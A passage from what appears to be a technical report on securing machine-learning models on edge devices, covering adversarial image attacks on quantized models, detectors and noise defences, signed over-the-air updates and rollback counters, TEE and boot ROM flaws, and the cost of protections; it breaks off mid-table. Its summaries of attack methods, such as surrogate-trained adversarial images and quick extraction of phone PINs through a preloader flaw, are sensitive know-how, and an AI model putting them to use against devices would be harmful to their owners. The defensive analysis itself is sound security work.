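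Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, avoided the problem without having the original model. They fed 50,000 images to a quantized model, recorded only the predicted category for each, and trained a full-precision surrogate on the results. For CIFAR-10, the surrogates agreed with the target on about 83% of images. This was enough because the same image can mislead two models with similar decision boundaries, even if their weights differ. Changes of at most about 3% of the colour scale reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The person detector was harder to mislead, and its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 73.4%.

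Collecting the answers took half an hour on the fastest of three microcontroller boards and 3.4 hours on the slowest, so hiding the weights gives limited protection. The attacker does need suitable images, however. Huckelberry and colleagues used the target models' training datasets, which would help an attacker more than independently collected photographs.

The paper describes the attack as exploiting weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, but its figures do not support this well. The attack reduced accuracy by 47.3 percentage points on the quantized CIFAR-10 model and by nearly as much, 44.6 points, on the full-precision one. Older attacks worked much less well on the quantized model, so the better conclusion is that researchers had overestimated how much protection quantization gives.

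Both studies fed altered images directly to the model as digital data. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that an attacker could print a reusable pattern on clothing or a number plate, but neither study tested this. A printed pattern would have to work at different distances and angles, and under different light.

### Cleaning or screening every input

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a program that processes each input before it reaches the model. This *input preprocessing* is meant to remove the attacker's change. *Feature Squeezing*, for instance, rounds the colours more coarsely and smooths the image. PixelDefend uses a second neural network to rebuild the image so that it looks more like the training data.

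In Costa and Pinto's tests, preprocessing removed small changes well but became less effective as the changes grew. They tested PixelDefend only on the smallest images because its network grows with image size. Unlike adversarial training, preprocessing has to run on every input, which takes time and memory on a microcontroller. Chips with circuits for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic can do this work more easily.

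These results apply to an attacker who does not know about the preprocessing. Costa and Pinto created the misleading images for the undefended models and then passed them through each filter. An attacker who knows which filter a device uses can search for changes that still mislead the model after filtering. That attacker can also take the new filter from any device that receives the update.

A *detector* flags suspicious inputs instead of repairing them. Feature Squeezing can also do this by comparing the model's outputs for the original and smoothed images and raising an alarm if they differ too much. This requires extra inferences, and the product needs a safe response to an alarm. A gate can stay closed until someone checks, but a car needs a different response because it cannot stop every time its detector flags a road sign.

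### Building the detector into an accelerator

Chen and Ray note in *GERALT* (2023) that detecting attacks normally more than doubles the computation for each image. They reduce the resulting delay with a combination of software and hardware. Three small networks check for signs of an attack, and the main classifier then uses their intermediate results and skips its own early layers.

Chen and Ray tested the design on an FPGA with 43 types of traffic sign. Sharing results between the networks did not harm classification, and accuracy rose from 93.63% to 94.70% with the best connection. The detector caught 94.8% of the misleading images. They report that the design was more than three times as fast as standard accelerators and used less energy, partly because it read external memory less often. However, those accelerators were also running a detection method, so the comparison does not show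 how much the detector slows the device.

The evidence on security is narrower because Chen and Ray used only DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Such changes are easy to disturb. In the earlier CIFAR-10 table, the 8-bit model was 78.4% accurate on DeepFool's images but only 9.8% accurate on AutoAttack's. A detector based on squeezing the image should therefore do unusually well against DeepFool.

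The tests also did not include an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker would look for an image that misleads the classifier without triggering the detector. This is harder than misleading the classifier alone, but the 94.8% figure does not measure how much harder.

Chen and Ray give no false-alarm rate either. Even at a rate of 1%, a camera that checks ten images a second would raise 360 false alarms an hour.

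### Adding errors by lowering the voltage

Another defence deliberately makes the hardware slightly unreliable, so that an attacker cannot learn the model's exact decision boundary. In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021) apply it to a small neural network that recognises malware from the instructions a program runs. They show that an attacker can copy the unprotected detector with less than 1% error and use the copy to disguise malware. Adding one harmless instruction to each block of a program's code cut the detection rate from about 92% to 24%.

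The defence lowers the chip's supply voltage without slowing its clock. The time a circuit needs to switch is roughly proportional to

*V* / (*V* − *V*ₜ)^*α*

where *V* is the supply voltage, *V*ₜ is the voltage at which a transistor turns on, and *α* depends on the manufacturing process. If *V*ₜ is 0.4 volts and *α* is 1.5, lowering *V* from 1.0 to 0.8 volts makes switching about 47% slower. Some calculations then miss the end of the clock cycle and produce errors, which vary from one inference to the next.

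Islam and colleagues claim that lowering the chip's voltage enough to cause errors makes the detector harder to copy and saves power, with only a small loss of accuracy and no retraining or new hardware. A maker could therefore add this defence to existing devices if their chips let software lower the voltage that far. Manufacturing differences affect the errors, so one voltage setting might not suit every unit.

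The threat model is an attacker who sees only the detector's answers and uses them to train a copy. An attacker who knows about the noise can submit the same input several times and take the majority answer. If random errors change an answer 10% of the time, the majority of five answers will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Inputs close to the decision boundary would need more repetitions. The attacker can also make larger changes to the disguised program, so that it is still classified as safe when the boundary moves. A convincing test of any noise defence has to include both methods.

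Islam and colleagues also use learning theory to argue that the noisy detector is provably harder to copy. This may only mean that copying it takes more queries, which is little obstacle to someone who owns the device.

Other approximate circuits save power with simplified arithmetic that makes the same errors every time. Such a chip behaves like a fixed model, so an attacker can train a surrogate on its outputs, as Huckelberry and colleagues did with quantized models.

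### When an attacker beats the detector

If a detector's weights are fixed in the silicon, an attack that gets past it will keep working on every unit until the owners replace the hardware. The maker can change the main model, or perhaps switch the detector off to stop false alarms, but cannot update the detector to catch the new attack.

Programmable weights make this much less serious, because the maker can retrain the detector and send out the new weights. *GERALT*'s design keeps its weights in memory buffers, so a chip based on it could allow such updates. The chip would still limit the choice of detector. Chen and Ray assign 63 of 64 groups of arithmetic units to detection and one to classification, so that both tasks finish at the same time. A detector with a different structure might leave some units idle until the other task finishes.

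A separate detector can be updated without changing the main model's answers. *GERALT* loses part of this advantage in exchange for speed, because its classifier works on the detector's intermediate results. New detector weights would change the classifier's input, so the developer would probably have to retrain and test both.

Updating the weights also does not stop attacks permanently, because an attacker can install the update on their own device and look for inputs that pass the new detector. Updates help the maker most when attackers adapt slowly or when each new attack takes a lot of work.

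### What a retrained model can fix

Releasing a new version of the main model does not necessarily stop old attacks. AutoAttack's images reduced the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model to 7.1% accuracy and, without the attack ever having used the 8-bit version, reduced that version to 9.8%. Huckelberry and colleagues' images also worked across different architectures. These tests used conversions and imitations of one model rather than successive releases, but the results suggest that retraining on similar data will leave many of the same weaknesses.

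A new version can also fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. After adversarial training, the 8-bit person detector's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.0% to 78.5%. If both figures come from the same test images, the old model was right and the new one wrong on at least 12.5% of them. Ensemble adversarial training was worse for this detector, lowering accuracy on ordinary images to 74.8% and raising accuracy under AutoAttack only from 2.2% to 2.3%.

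An update can make a model fail on inputs it used to handle, even if its overall accuracy stays the same. If the old and new versions are each 90% accurate but make entirely different mistakes, a tenth of all inputs worked before the update and fail after it. For a gate camera, those failures might all involve one regular visitor's vehicles. The developer should therefore compare the versions image by image, and test the new one against both saved attacks and attacks designed for it, before releasing it to a small group of devices.

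## How a fix reaches devices already in use

A retrained model or a better checksum protects a device only once the device is running it. The gate camera has no internet connection, so someone has to visit it with each new version. Phones and many cars can receive an *over-the-air update*, which is new software delivered through a network. This is much faster than a visit, but it gives attackers a new target, because anyone who controls the update system can change the software on every device at once.

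### One update, step by step

Designers of update systems can draw on several public specifications. *The Update Framework* (TUF) describes how to protect a collection of software even if attackers steal some of its signing keys. Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain dozens of small computers from different suppliers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a format called the SUIT *manifest*, a small file that describes an update. The manifest specifies where to find the new code or data, which devices it applies to and how cryptography protects it (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026, *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates*). The format was still a draft in June 2026.

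Suppose a company has a version of the gate camera that does connect to the internet, and wants to extend the model's checksums to its biases, which CoarseHammer attacks. An update that follows these specifications might go like this:

1. The developer builds the new model file and gives it a higher version number, say 8 instead of 7. Keeping a record of the data, tools and settings that produced the file makes it easier to notice later if someone tampered with the build.
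2. The developer tests the file in its quantized form on every type of chip that will run it. This can catch faults that are absent from the full-precision model.
3. The developer calculates the file's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, puts it in the manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. An attacker without the key cannot pass off another file as the update.
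4. The developer publishes the file and manifest, but at first offers them to only 1% of the cameras. If version 8 has a serious fault, the other 99% never receive it.
5. The camera checks the manifest's signature, version number and device type, downloads the file and compares its hash. These checks stop forged files, damaged downloads and genuine files meant for a different camera.
6. The camera stores version 8 beside version 7, which keeps running. A power cut during the installation therefore leaves a working model in place.
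7. The camera switches to version 8 in a single action, so it never runs a mixture of the two.
8. The camera tries the new model on a few stored pictures. If the application crashes or gives wrong answers, the camera goes back to version 7.
9. Once version 8 has worked for a while, the camera raises its *rollback counter*, a number in protected storage that gives the oldest version it will accept. From then on, an attacker cannot reinstall version 7, even though its signature is still valid.
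10. The camera reports which version it is running. The developer can then find cameras that missed the update and stop the release if failures increase.

The camera has to confirm that version 8 works before it raises the counter. If it raises the counter too early and version 8 is faulty, it cannot go back to version 7. If it never raises the counter, anyone who can reinstall the old file can still exploit the old flaw. This *rollback protection* is therefore a compromise between recovering from faulty updates and keeping attackers out.

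A valid signature also does not show that an update is recent. An attacker who controls the camera's network could hide version 8 by continuing to send last month's manifest. TUF prevents this with a timestamp file that expires quickly, perhaps after a day. If the camera cannot get a fresh one, it can detect that something is wrong. Another TUF file lists the current versions of all the others, so that an attacker cannot combine old and new ones.

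TUF uses different keys for these files. The root keys are the most important because they are used to sign the list of other keys the device trusts. The developer keeps them offline and might require three out of five people to sign any change to that list. A thief who steals only the timestamp key from an online server can hide a new update for longer, but cannot make the camera install other software. The holders of the root keys can then replace the stolen key.

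Uptane divides the work further because a car's computers need compatible software versions. A new pedestrian detector, for example, may need a particular driver for its accelerator. One repository, protected by offline keys, lists all the genuine software. Another, called the director, works online and chooses the right combination for each car. The car installs a file only if both list it, so an attacker who takes over the director can choose only from genuine files, though they could still choose a harmful combination.

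### Old software that the TEE still accepts

Many phones fail to raise the rollback counter. Programs that run inside a TEE, called *trusted applications*, do jobs such as checking fingerprints or decrypting films. Many Android phones keep these programs in ordinary storage and load them into the TEE when needed. After the maker fixes a flaw in one, the old version still has a valid signature. An attacker who controls the main operating system can put the old version back, ask the TEE to load it and then use the flaw.

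Busch, Mao and Payer explain in *Spill the TeA* how the counter should prevent this in OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TEEs. The phone keeps a list of version numbers in a protected part of its storage, which accepts changes only from software that holds a secret key. If the list gives 5 for the fingerprint program, the TEE rejects version 4 but loads version 5 or 6. After loading version 6, it changes the number in the list to 6. But if the maker fixes the flaw and leaves the version number at 5, the phone will still load the faulty program.

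Busch, Mao and Payer collected 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 firmware releases by the five most common phone makers, and searched them for 37 known vulnerabilities. They found only 190 cases in which a maker had raised a counter. On the latest firmware, 265 vulnerable programs could still be loaded, affecting 29 of the 51 phone models. They confirmed this on real devices and took control of old trusted applications on two fully updated phones, a Samsung Galaxy S10 and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A. The TEE on the Redmi accepted a program that came from another model and had never been part of the Redmi's own firmware.

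A model can be exposed even if its own software has no flaws. Attackers have used a single faulty trusted application to take over an entire TEE, which presumably lets them read any model inside. A company that puts its model in the TEE therefore also depends on old fingerprint and payment programs that it did not write. Removing a program from new firmware is not enough, because Busch and colleagues found that phones would still load some discontinued programs.

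Some phones are hard to fix. BeanPod, a TEE on many cheaper phones, uses a file format with no place for a rollback counter. Samsung told the researchers that it had applied rollback prevention to phones released after the Galaxy S22, but that the change was too large for the older phones they had reported. On Pixel phones since the Pixel 6, Google avoids the problem by building all trusted applications into the signed firmware and preventing the TEE from loading others later. This design excludes other companies' trusted applications, so an outside developer could not add a protected model.

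Raising the counter on only one of several affected products can help attackers. Samsung raised the counter for a video-protection program on the Galaxy A10 after fixing a critical flaw, but not on the S10, A40 or S20, which used the same code. Anyone comparing the firmware could see that the old version probably had a serious flaw, then try that version on the other phones. Makers therefore need to raise the counter on all affected products at about the same time, and before they publish the vulnerability.

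The firmware in the study dates from 2023 and earlier, but a more recent conference talk, CCC's *Not To Be Trusted*, still describes missing rollback protection for trusted applications as widespread.

Ordinary apps have a similar weakness. *Android update fixes vulnerability that let system apps be downgraded beyond factory* (Rahman) describes a change that stops anyone from replacing a preinstalled Android app with a version older than the one in the system image. This minimum version rises only when the device maker puts a newer app in the system image. A developer who sends a model file separately from the app has to build an equivalent check.

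### Stolen keys and faulty updates

A signature protects an update only while the private key stays secret. Zhuravlev (2022), in *There's Another Hole In Your SoC*, studied Teclast tablets with chips from Unisoc, which supplies processors for cheap Android devices. Teclast had signed the tablets' bootloaders with Unisoc's default private key, which anyone could download from GitHub. It had also left the chips' start-up signature check off. A Motorola phone with a related chip used Motorola's own key and did check signatures, so the weakness came from Teclast's choices rather than the chip.

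How hard it is to replace a stolen key depends on where the device stores the information it uses to check signatures. If an app checks the model file's signature, the developer can release a version that uses a new key to check it. The key that protects the start of the boot process can be harder to replace. On Unisoc's chips, the maker stores a fingerprint of this key in *fuses*, tiny parts of the chip that can be set only once. If the key is stolen, the device cannot switch to another unless the designers included spare keys and a way to cancel the old one.

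Updates can also do great damage without an attacker. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half, but many computers crashed every time they started and could not download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. Like most model updates, the file contained data for an existing program, so an update that leaves the code unchanged is not necessarily safe.

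A staged release and a stored old version would limit this kind of failure. They work less well against a model that runs normally but gives worse answers. A self-test on 20 stored pictures will detect a camera model that returns nonsense, but probably not one that has stopped recognising one type of van. Comparing the old and new versions image by image before the release is more likely to catch that.

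### Five delivery routes

How fast a fix arrives depends mostly on how many organisations have to act. The table compares five routes. The firmware row gives measured times, and the other four give estimates based on who has to approve and send the change.

| Route | Who controls it | What it can change | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file from the app's developer | The developer, and the app store if the model is part of the app | Weights, obfuscation, checksums, watermarks | Days for devices that are online |
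| Model managed by the operating system | Google or Apple | The model that many apps share | Days to months, on the platform's schedule |
| Driver or operating system | Operating system, chip and device makers | Memory management, permissions, control of the accelerator | Weeks to months |
| Firmware and TEE software | The chip maker writes the fix; the device maker delivers it | Flaws in isolation, later boot stages, rollback counters | 99 days on average from public disclosure to a raised counter, in the cases where makers raised it |
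| New silicon | The chip maker, and then the owner who buys a new device | Boot ROM, ECC, masked circuits | Years |

Developers have the most control over a fix they can deliver as a model file, either from their own server or in a new version of the app. Even a defence against electromagnetic measurements, such as the Edge TPU retrofit, can take this form. Apple's App Store lets developers spread an automatic app update over seven days and pause it if something goes wrong.

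An app can also use a model that belongs to the operating system. On Android, a system service called AICore stores and updates Google's Gemini Nano model for the apps that use it. Apple updates its on-device language model together with the operating system. One update then fixes the model for every app, and developers don't have to store or send their own copies. But they cannot fix the model themselves or choose when it changes, and an app carefully tested with one version may behave differently after an update.

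Firmware fixes take longer because the chip maker usually cannot send them directly to the device. Qualcomm's *June 2026 Security Bulletin* (2026) lists two critical flaws in the part of its chips that runs StrongBox, Android's most strongly protected store for keys. Qualcomm notified device makers of these flaws on 6 April, eight weeks before it published them on 1 June, and of several others in the bulletin six months before. It recommends that device makers install the patches as soon as possible, but tells owners to ask their device's maker whether it has done so.

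It is not unusual for device makers to learn of flaws close to the TEE six months before the public bulletin. Qualcomm's *December 2025 Security Bulletin* (2025) covers a flaw that gave the main operating system access to private communication between trusted applications, which device makers had known about since 2 June. Qualcomm's *March 2026 Security Bulletin* (2026) covers a memory flaw that could occur when a program calls a trusted application, which they had known about since 1 September 2025.

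These dates show how long a head start device makers get, not when phones receive the patch. If a maker delivers the fix and raises the counter during that head start, attackers can't use the published details on an updated phone. Busch and colleagues found that Samsung did this on its older phones with the Kinibi TEE, where the average delay after publication was zero. On later phones with Samsung's own TEE, TEEGRIS, the average was 245 days. Since the newer software had the longer delay, the difference probably came from how Samsung organised its updates. The newest phones in the study, the S21 and S22, received regular counter increases.

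All these averages leave out the vulnerable programs whose counters never changed. They also exclude any delay by owners who postpone an update after the maker releases it. The real delay across all phones must therefore be longer than 99 days.

### How much data an update moves

A language model with 6 billion weights takes up 3 GB at 4 bits per weight. Sending it to a million devices means transferring 3 million GB. If half of the devices download it in the first 14 days, the servers have to send an average of about 10 gigabits per second during that time. Each download takes 20 minutes on a 20-megabit-per-second connection.

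A developer can sometimes send an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes how the main model behaves, instead of a whole new model. A 50 MB adapter for a million devices totals 50 terabytes (TB), one sixtieth as much, and each device downloads it in 20 seconds. Sending only the differences between two versions shrinks the download less for models than for ordinary programs, because retraining usually changes most of the weights slightly.

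Adapters can correct some wrong answers, but they cannot replace broken obfuscation of the main weights or repair the program that loads those weights. An adapter also works only with the model version it was trained for. Apple, for example, requires developers to train a new adapter for each version of its system model.

Storage can be a bigger obstacle than the network. Keeping the old model alongside the new one requires another 3 GB of free space, which a nearly full phone may not have. The app could delete the old model first, but then it would have no working model if the download failed or the new model did not work.

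### How long a fleet stays exposed

The speed of an update matters less when some devices never receive it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a million devices in use, with ages evenly spread, and that owners discard each one after exactly four years. The devices then have an average of 730 days of use left. Suppose also that the company releases a fix that can reach 90% of the devices, and that every 14 days, half of the reachable devices still without the fix install it.

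The number of updatable devices still without the fix after *t* days is

900,000 × 2^(−*t*/14)

Adding up the number of vulnerable devices on each day gives the total exposure in *device-days*, where one device-day is one vulnerable device in use for one day. With a half-life of 14 days, the average wait for the update is 14/ln 2, or about 20.2 days, so the devices that can be updated contribute about 18 million device-days. The 100,000 devices that cannot be updated are a tenth of the total, but they stay vulnerable for an average of 730 days each, which adds 73 million device-days, or four fifths of the exposure.

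The table shows what happens if the assumptions change. In the last row, the flaw is in the hardware, so it disappears only when owners replace their devices with ones that have a corrected chip.

| Situation | Updatable devices (million device-days) | Other devices (million device-days) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 18 | 73 | 91 |
| Half-life of 7 days instead of 14 | 9 | 73 | 82 |
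| 95% updatable instead of 90% | 19 | 37 | 56 |
| The devices that cannot be updated are the oldest 10% | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| No update possible | 0 | 730 | 730 |

Reaching half of the devices that miss the update reduces the exposure by about 35 million device-days, almost four times as much as doubling the speed of the update. With a half-life of 14 days, these devices account for most of the exposure once they exceed about 2.7% of all devices.

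This result depends on which devices miss the update. Makers usually stop supporting their oldest products first, at the end of the *support period*, the time during which a manufacturer commits, or is obliged by law, to provide security updates. If the devices that miss the update are the oldest tenth and owners discard them after four years, they contribute only 7 million device-days. But people often keep using devices after support ends. If owners kept these devices in use for two more years, the figure would rise to 80 million.

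The calculation also starts on the day of the release. If the company released the fix 99 days after the flaw became public, the updatable devices would add about 86 million device-days during the wait, more than the 73 million from devices that never get the fix. A company that responds slowly should therefore treat shortening that delay as at least as urgent as reaching more devices.

No public count shows what share of phones, cameras or cars cannot receive a fix. The figure of 29 vulnerable phone models out of 51 does not measure this share, because it counts rare and very popular models equally. It also includes phones that still receive updates but accept old trusted applications.

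Device-days are a useful measure for attacks on individual owners, such as corrupting the model in someone's car, but much less useful for model theft. A thief needs only one vulnerable device, and an update that reaches 99% of a million devices still leaves 10,000 vulnerable. The developer can reduce the damage by not sending newer models to devices without the fix.

### Flaws that no update can reach

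The boot ROM is the main example of code that stays the same for a device's whole life. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published weaknesses in the boot ROMs of chips from two large makers. Exploiting them requires physical access to the device, which a model thief can get by buying one.

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) describes a flaw in seven series of Qualcomm chips (CVE-2026-25262). An attacker with physical access can bypass the signature checks at start-up and run their own code with the highest privileges. Kaspersky's researchers found the flaw and reported it to Qualcomm in March 2025. They rate the attack's complexity as high. A notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, lists the flaw as critical, although its severity score is 6.9 out of 10.

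Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) reports that Qualcomm confirmed the flaw and promised to remove it from future chips, but that existing devices cannot be fixed. Qualcomm listed the flaw in a bulletin dated 4 May 2026, according to the Cyber Centre's *Qualcomm security advisory* (2026). The affected chips are in cheap smartphones, car control units, payment terminals and modems for industrial equipment. Some of these products stay in use for much longer than a phone, so their owners could take more than the four years assumed above to replace them.

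According to Kaspersky, an attacker needs only a cable and a few minutes with the device. This is consistent with the high complexity rating, because a difficult attack can be quick once someone has prepared it. The researchers could not confirm that malicious code would survive a complete loss of power, so letting the battery run down will probably remove it. That helps the owner of a phone tampered with at a repair shop, but not a developer whose model the attacker has already copied.

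Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) reports that researchers gained complete control of MediaTek's Dimensity 7300, a recent chip in many Android phones, by opening a phone and disturbing the chip with electromagnetic pulses during start-up. Each attempt had a 0.1 to 1% chance of working, but they could try about once a second, so success takes about two to 17 minutes on average.

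MediaTek does not regard the finding as a fault. It told the researchers that such attacks are "out of scope" because it designed the chip for consumer products, and that products with stronger security needs should have their own protections. Ledger, which sells cryptocurrency wallets containing secure elements, recommends keeping secrets in a secure element. It has a commercial interest in this advice, but the experiment supports its point about the main processor. A secure element could hold a model's decryption key but is far too small to run a large model, so the weights would still have to enter the main processor.

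A different flaw in MediaTek chips, CVE-2026-20435, is one stage later, in the preloader that the boot ROM starts. An update can replace the preloader because it is in ordinary storage. MediaTek's *Product Security Bulletin* (2026) describes a logic error that could let someone read a device's unique identifiers, and rates it medium severity. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-20435 (GCVE-0-2026-20435)* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, adds that the attacker needs physical access but no further privileges or user action.

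The flaw's practical effect sounds more serious than its "medium" rating. Mohammed reports in *Critical Security Flaw Exposes Millions of MediaTek-Powered Android Phones* that researchers from Ledger connected a CMF Phone 1 to a laptop and, in 45 seconds, recovered its PIN, decrypted its storage and extracted the secret phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. MediaTek sent patches to phone makers on 5 January 2026, but each maker still had to deliver them to its phones. When MediaTek published the flaw eight weeks later, on 2 March, it said it knew of no attacks using it.

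MediaTek's list of chips with the preloader flaw includes the Dimensity 7300, so that chip has both weaknesses. The patch blocks the 45-second attack, but someone with laboratory equipment can still open the phone and attack the boot ROM. The patch is still worth installing because far more people can plug in a cable than can attack the boot ROM. It also needs rollback protection, since without it an attacker may be able to reinstall the old preloader.

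Attackers can exploit some boot ROM flaws without physical access. One of the flaws Zhuravlev found in Unisoc's chips could let malicious software that has already gained high privileges on the device install a hidden, persistent backdoor that starts before the operating system. Two of the chips, the T618 and T700, contained the same boot ROM code, so a single mistake affected more than one product.

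The developer and the device maker can still fix the software that loads after a faulty boot ROM, which removes easier ways to attack the device. The developer can also keep its most valuable models off the affected chips. Weaknesses in other fixed circuits, such as the graphics card memory that GPUThor attacks, also require a new part.

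## What each kind of protection costs over a product's life

A new chip costs far more than a new file, but the price of a replacement is only one of the costs of a protection. A company also pays to design the protection, fit it to each device and keep it up to date, and somebody pays for the electricity it uses. One way to add up these costs is

total cost = *F* + *N* × (*p* + *r*) + *k* × *c* + *L*

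- *F* is fixed engineering, the work a company does once however many devices it sells, such as writing an obfuscation tool or adapting a circuit board to take another chip.
- *N* is the number of devices.
- *p* is the price of the extra parts in each device.
- *r* is the extra running cost of each device over its whole life, mostly electricity.
- *k* is the number of revisions and *c* is the average cost of one, including testing and delivery.
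- *L* is the expected loss from attacks that succeed anyway, meaning the probability of each attack multiplied by the damage it would do.

The maker buys the parts a protection needs, but the device's owner usually pays for the electricity it uses. A maker that counts only its own costs may therefore choose a protection that is expensive to run.

### The price of a part

A secure element is one of the easiest protections to price. Microchip's *ATECC608C* product page lists most versions of this current model at $0.73 to $0.83 for a single chip and $0.49 to $0.55 each for 5,000 or more. The chip stores up to 16 keys or other secrets and helps check software signatures at start-up. It also has two counters that only go up, which a maker could use for rollback protection. The chip would protect a model's key but not the model's weights during inference.

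Preloaded keys add to the price of a chip. Microchip's *ATECC608B-TNGACT*, an older model that includes them, costs $1.02 to $1.58. A company that buys blank chips has to load the keys itself, which makes some of this cost a fixed engineering cost.

Security features inside a processor are rarely priced separately. Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a small chip with TrustZone and signature checks at start-up, costs $0.80 in the largest reels, and its predecessor costs $0.70, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. The extra ten cents also covers faster processor cores and more memory. It may not reflect the full difference in manufacturing cost, because the chip's silicon die nearly doubled in size, from 2.7 to 5.3 square millimetres, as Raspberry Pi noted at the launch.

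### The price of a chip design

A company that needs a circuit nobody sells has to pay to have a chip designed. A teaching example, the University of Cambridge's *ASIC Costs*, allows $1.25 million for hardware engineers, $4 million for software engineers and $3 million for *masks*, the stencils a factory uses to print a chip's layers. These add up to $8.25 million, although the page gives a total of $8.125 million. Each wafer of finished chips costs another $5,000.

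Masks for newer manufacturing processes are much more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts a set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for processes from 90 to 45 nanometres, more than $1 million at 28, more than $10 million at 7 and up to about $40 million at 3. Cambridge's figure of $3 million for a 45-nanometre set is well above SemiAnalysis' figure for that process, perhaps because Cambridge's example dates from when the process was newer.

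Estimates for whole designs are higher still, and less reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an estimate by the consultancy IBS for a fairly large chip. Software accounts for $314 million of it and *verification* (checking a design before manufacture) for $154 million. But Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* argues such headline figures are inflated. Between 2014 and 2018, IBS cut its estimate for a 28-nanometre chip from about $85 million to $51 million, and for a 16- or 14-nanometre chip from about $310 million to $106 million. A similar cut would reduce its $542.2 million estimate for a 5-nanometre chip to about $280 million.

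These totals are also based on far more new work than a security circuit needs. In *The EDA Primer*, Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) estimate that companies design only 20 to 30% of the logic in most modern chips themselves and license or reuse the rest. A maker that adds a protection to a chip it was already designing pays for the extra circuit, its verification and any delay.

Chip revisions are hard to avoid. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who design chips reported that the first manufactured version worked, down from 14.4% in 2024. Wong and colleagues say that a mask set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars and that each revision delays mass production by months. A budget for a new protective circuit should therefore include at least one revision.

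Raspberry Pi offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from its RP2350 chip. Its *Security through transparency* reports that it paid $20,000 for each of four successful attacks, all of which required physical access. Nearly a year after the chip's launch, Raspberry Pi released a corrected version with a new boot ROM. It saved work by changing only some of the wiring layers, but did not fix a weakness in the memory that stores the chip's keys. By then it had sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350, and chips already in use kept their original boot ROM. Raspberry Pi's announcement does not give the cost of the revision, but it was probably much more than the $80,000 paid in prizes.

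### Electricity, downloads and testing

The running cost depends on how often the model runs. Suppose a software defence uses an extra 0.1 joules per inference and electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A camera that checks ten images a second would use one extra watt continuously, which would cost about $8.76 over five years, more than the price of a dozen secure elements. For a phone that runs the model 100 times a day, the extra electricity would cost about a tenth of a cent over the same period.

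Downloads are often cheap by comparison. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte, sending a 3 GB model to a million devices would cost $60,000, and sending a 50 MB adapter would cost $1,000. Mobile data can cost much more. If a carmaker paid $1 per gigabyte, sending the full model to a million cars would cost $3 million per update.

Testing adds to the cost of every revision, and a company that supports five types of chip has to test on all five. If a round of tests cost $50,000, testing two revisions a year for five years would cost $500,000. Some products, such as medical devices, may also need a new official assessment after a change. The price of an assessment varies with the product and the change, so a company should get a quote before choosing a defence it expects to revise often.

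The expected loss is the hardest term to estimate, because security research usually shows whether an attack works but seldom measures how often anyone tries it. Rough estimates can still set a limit on spending. If theft of a model would cost its developer $10 million, a defence that lowers the probability of theft from 20% to 10% is worth up to $1 million.

### A break-even example

The following example is hypothetical. A software defence costs $0.5 million to build and $0.2 million a year to maintain for five years, or $1.5 million in total. A hardware part gives the same protection and costs $0.3 million to integrate and $1 per device. The two cost the same when

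1.5 million = 0.3 million + 1 × *N*

which gives *N* = 1.2 million devices. The hardware is cheaper for smaller numbers and the software for larger ones, because the software costs the same however many devices the company sells.

Now suppose that the software slows inference so much that every device needs a processor costing $3 more.

| Devices | Software | Hardware | Software with the dearer processor |
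|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.5 million | $0.4 million | $1.8 million |
| 1.2 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $5.1 million |
| 5 million | $1.5 million | $5.3 million | $16.5 million |

The hardware is now cheaper at any number of devices, and its advantage grows with sales. If the better processor cost only $0.50 more, the break-even point would double to 2.4 million devices, and at $1 or more the software would never become cheaper.

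A slowdown adds to the cost of parts only if it makes the processor too slow for the product. EfficientNet ran at 16 images a second with the Edge TPU retrofit, for example, which is enough for a product that needs ten. A product that needs 30 would require a faster chip, which can add several dollars per device.

For devices already sold, the hardware column disappears. The maker cannot fit a faster processor either, so the owner has to accept any slowdown.

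### Why published overheads cannot be ranked in one list

A company can't simply take these costs from the percentages in research papers, because papers measure them against different baselines. TZ-LLM's delay, for instance, looks far larger when compared with a model already in memory than with one loaded from storage. Lee and colleagues also warn that masking overheads, which researchers have measured mostly on small models, may not carry over to larger designs.

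In *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (2025), Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues made a better comparison at the Politecnico di Torino by testing five software defences under the same conditions. They used five image-recognition networks and simulated accidental hardware faults, not attacks. One type of fault flipped a bit in a stored weight, and the other corrupted many results during a calculation, as a faulty arithmetic unit might.

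Ranger limits the network's signals in a finished model, whereas Adaptive Clipper builds in similar limits and retrains the model. Swap ReLU6 also limits the signals, but it changes the order of the network's steps. The median filter replaces each value with the median of three neighbouring values. Triple calculation does every calculation three times and takes the majority result.

The table gives results for ResNet18, one of the networks. Effort is the researchers' own score out of 10 for the changes and training each method needs. The second-to-last column shows how much of its normal accuracy each version lost when a flip hit the most damaging bit of a weight, and the last column shows the loss at the highest rate of calculation errors.

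| Method | Effort | Estimated extra time | Normal accuracy | Loss from a weight flip | Loss from calculation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 85.7% | 39.5% | 18.9% |
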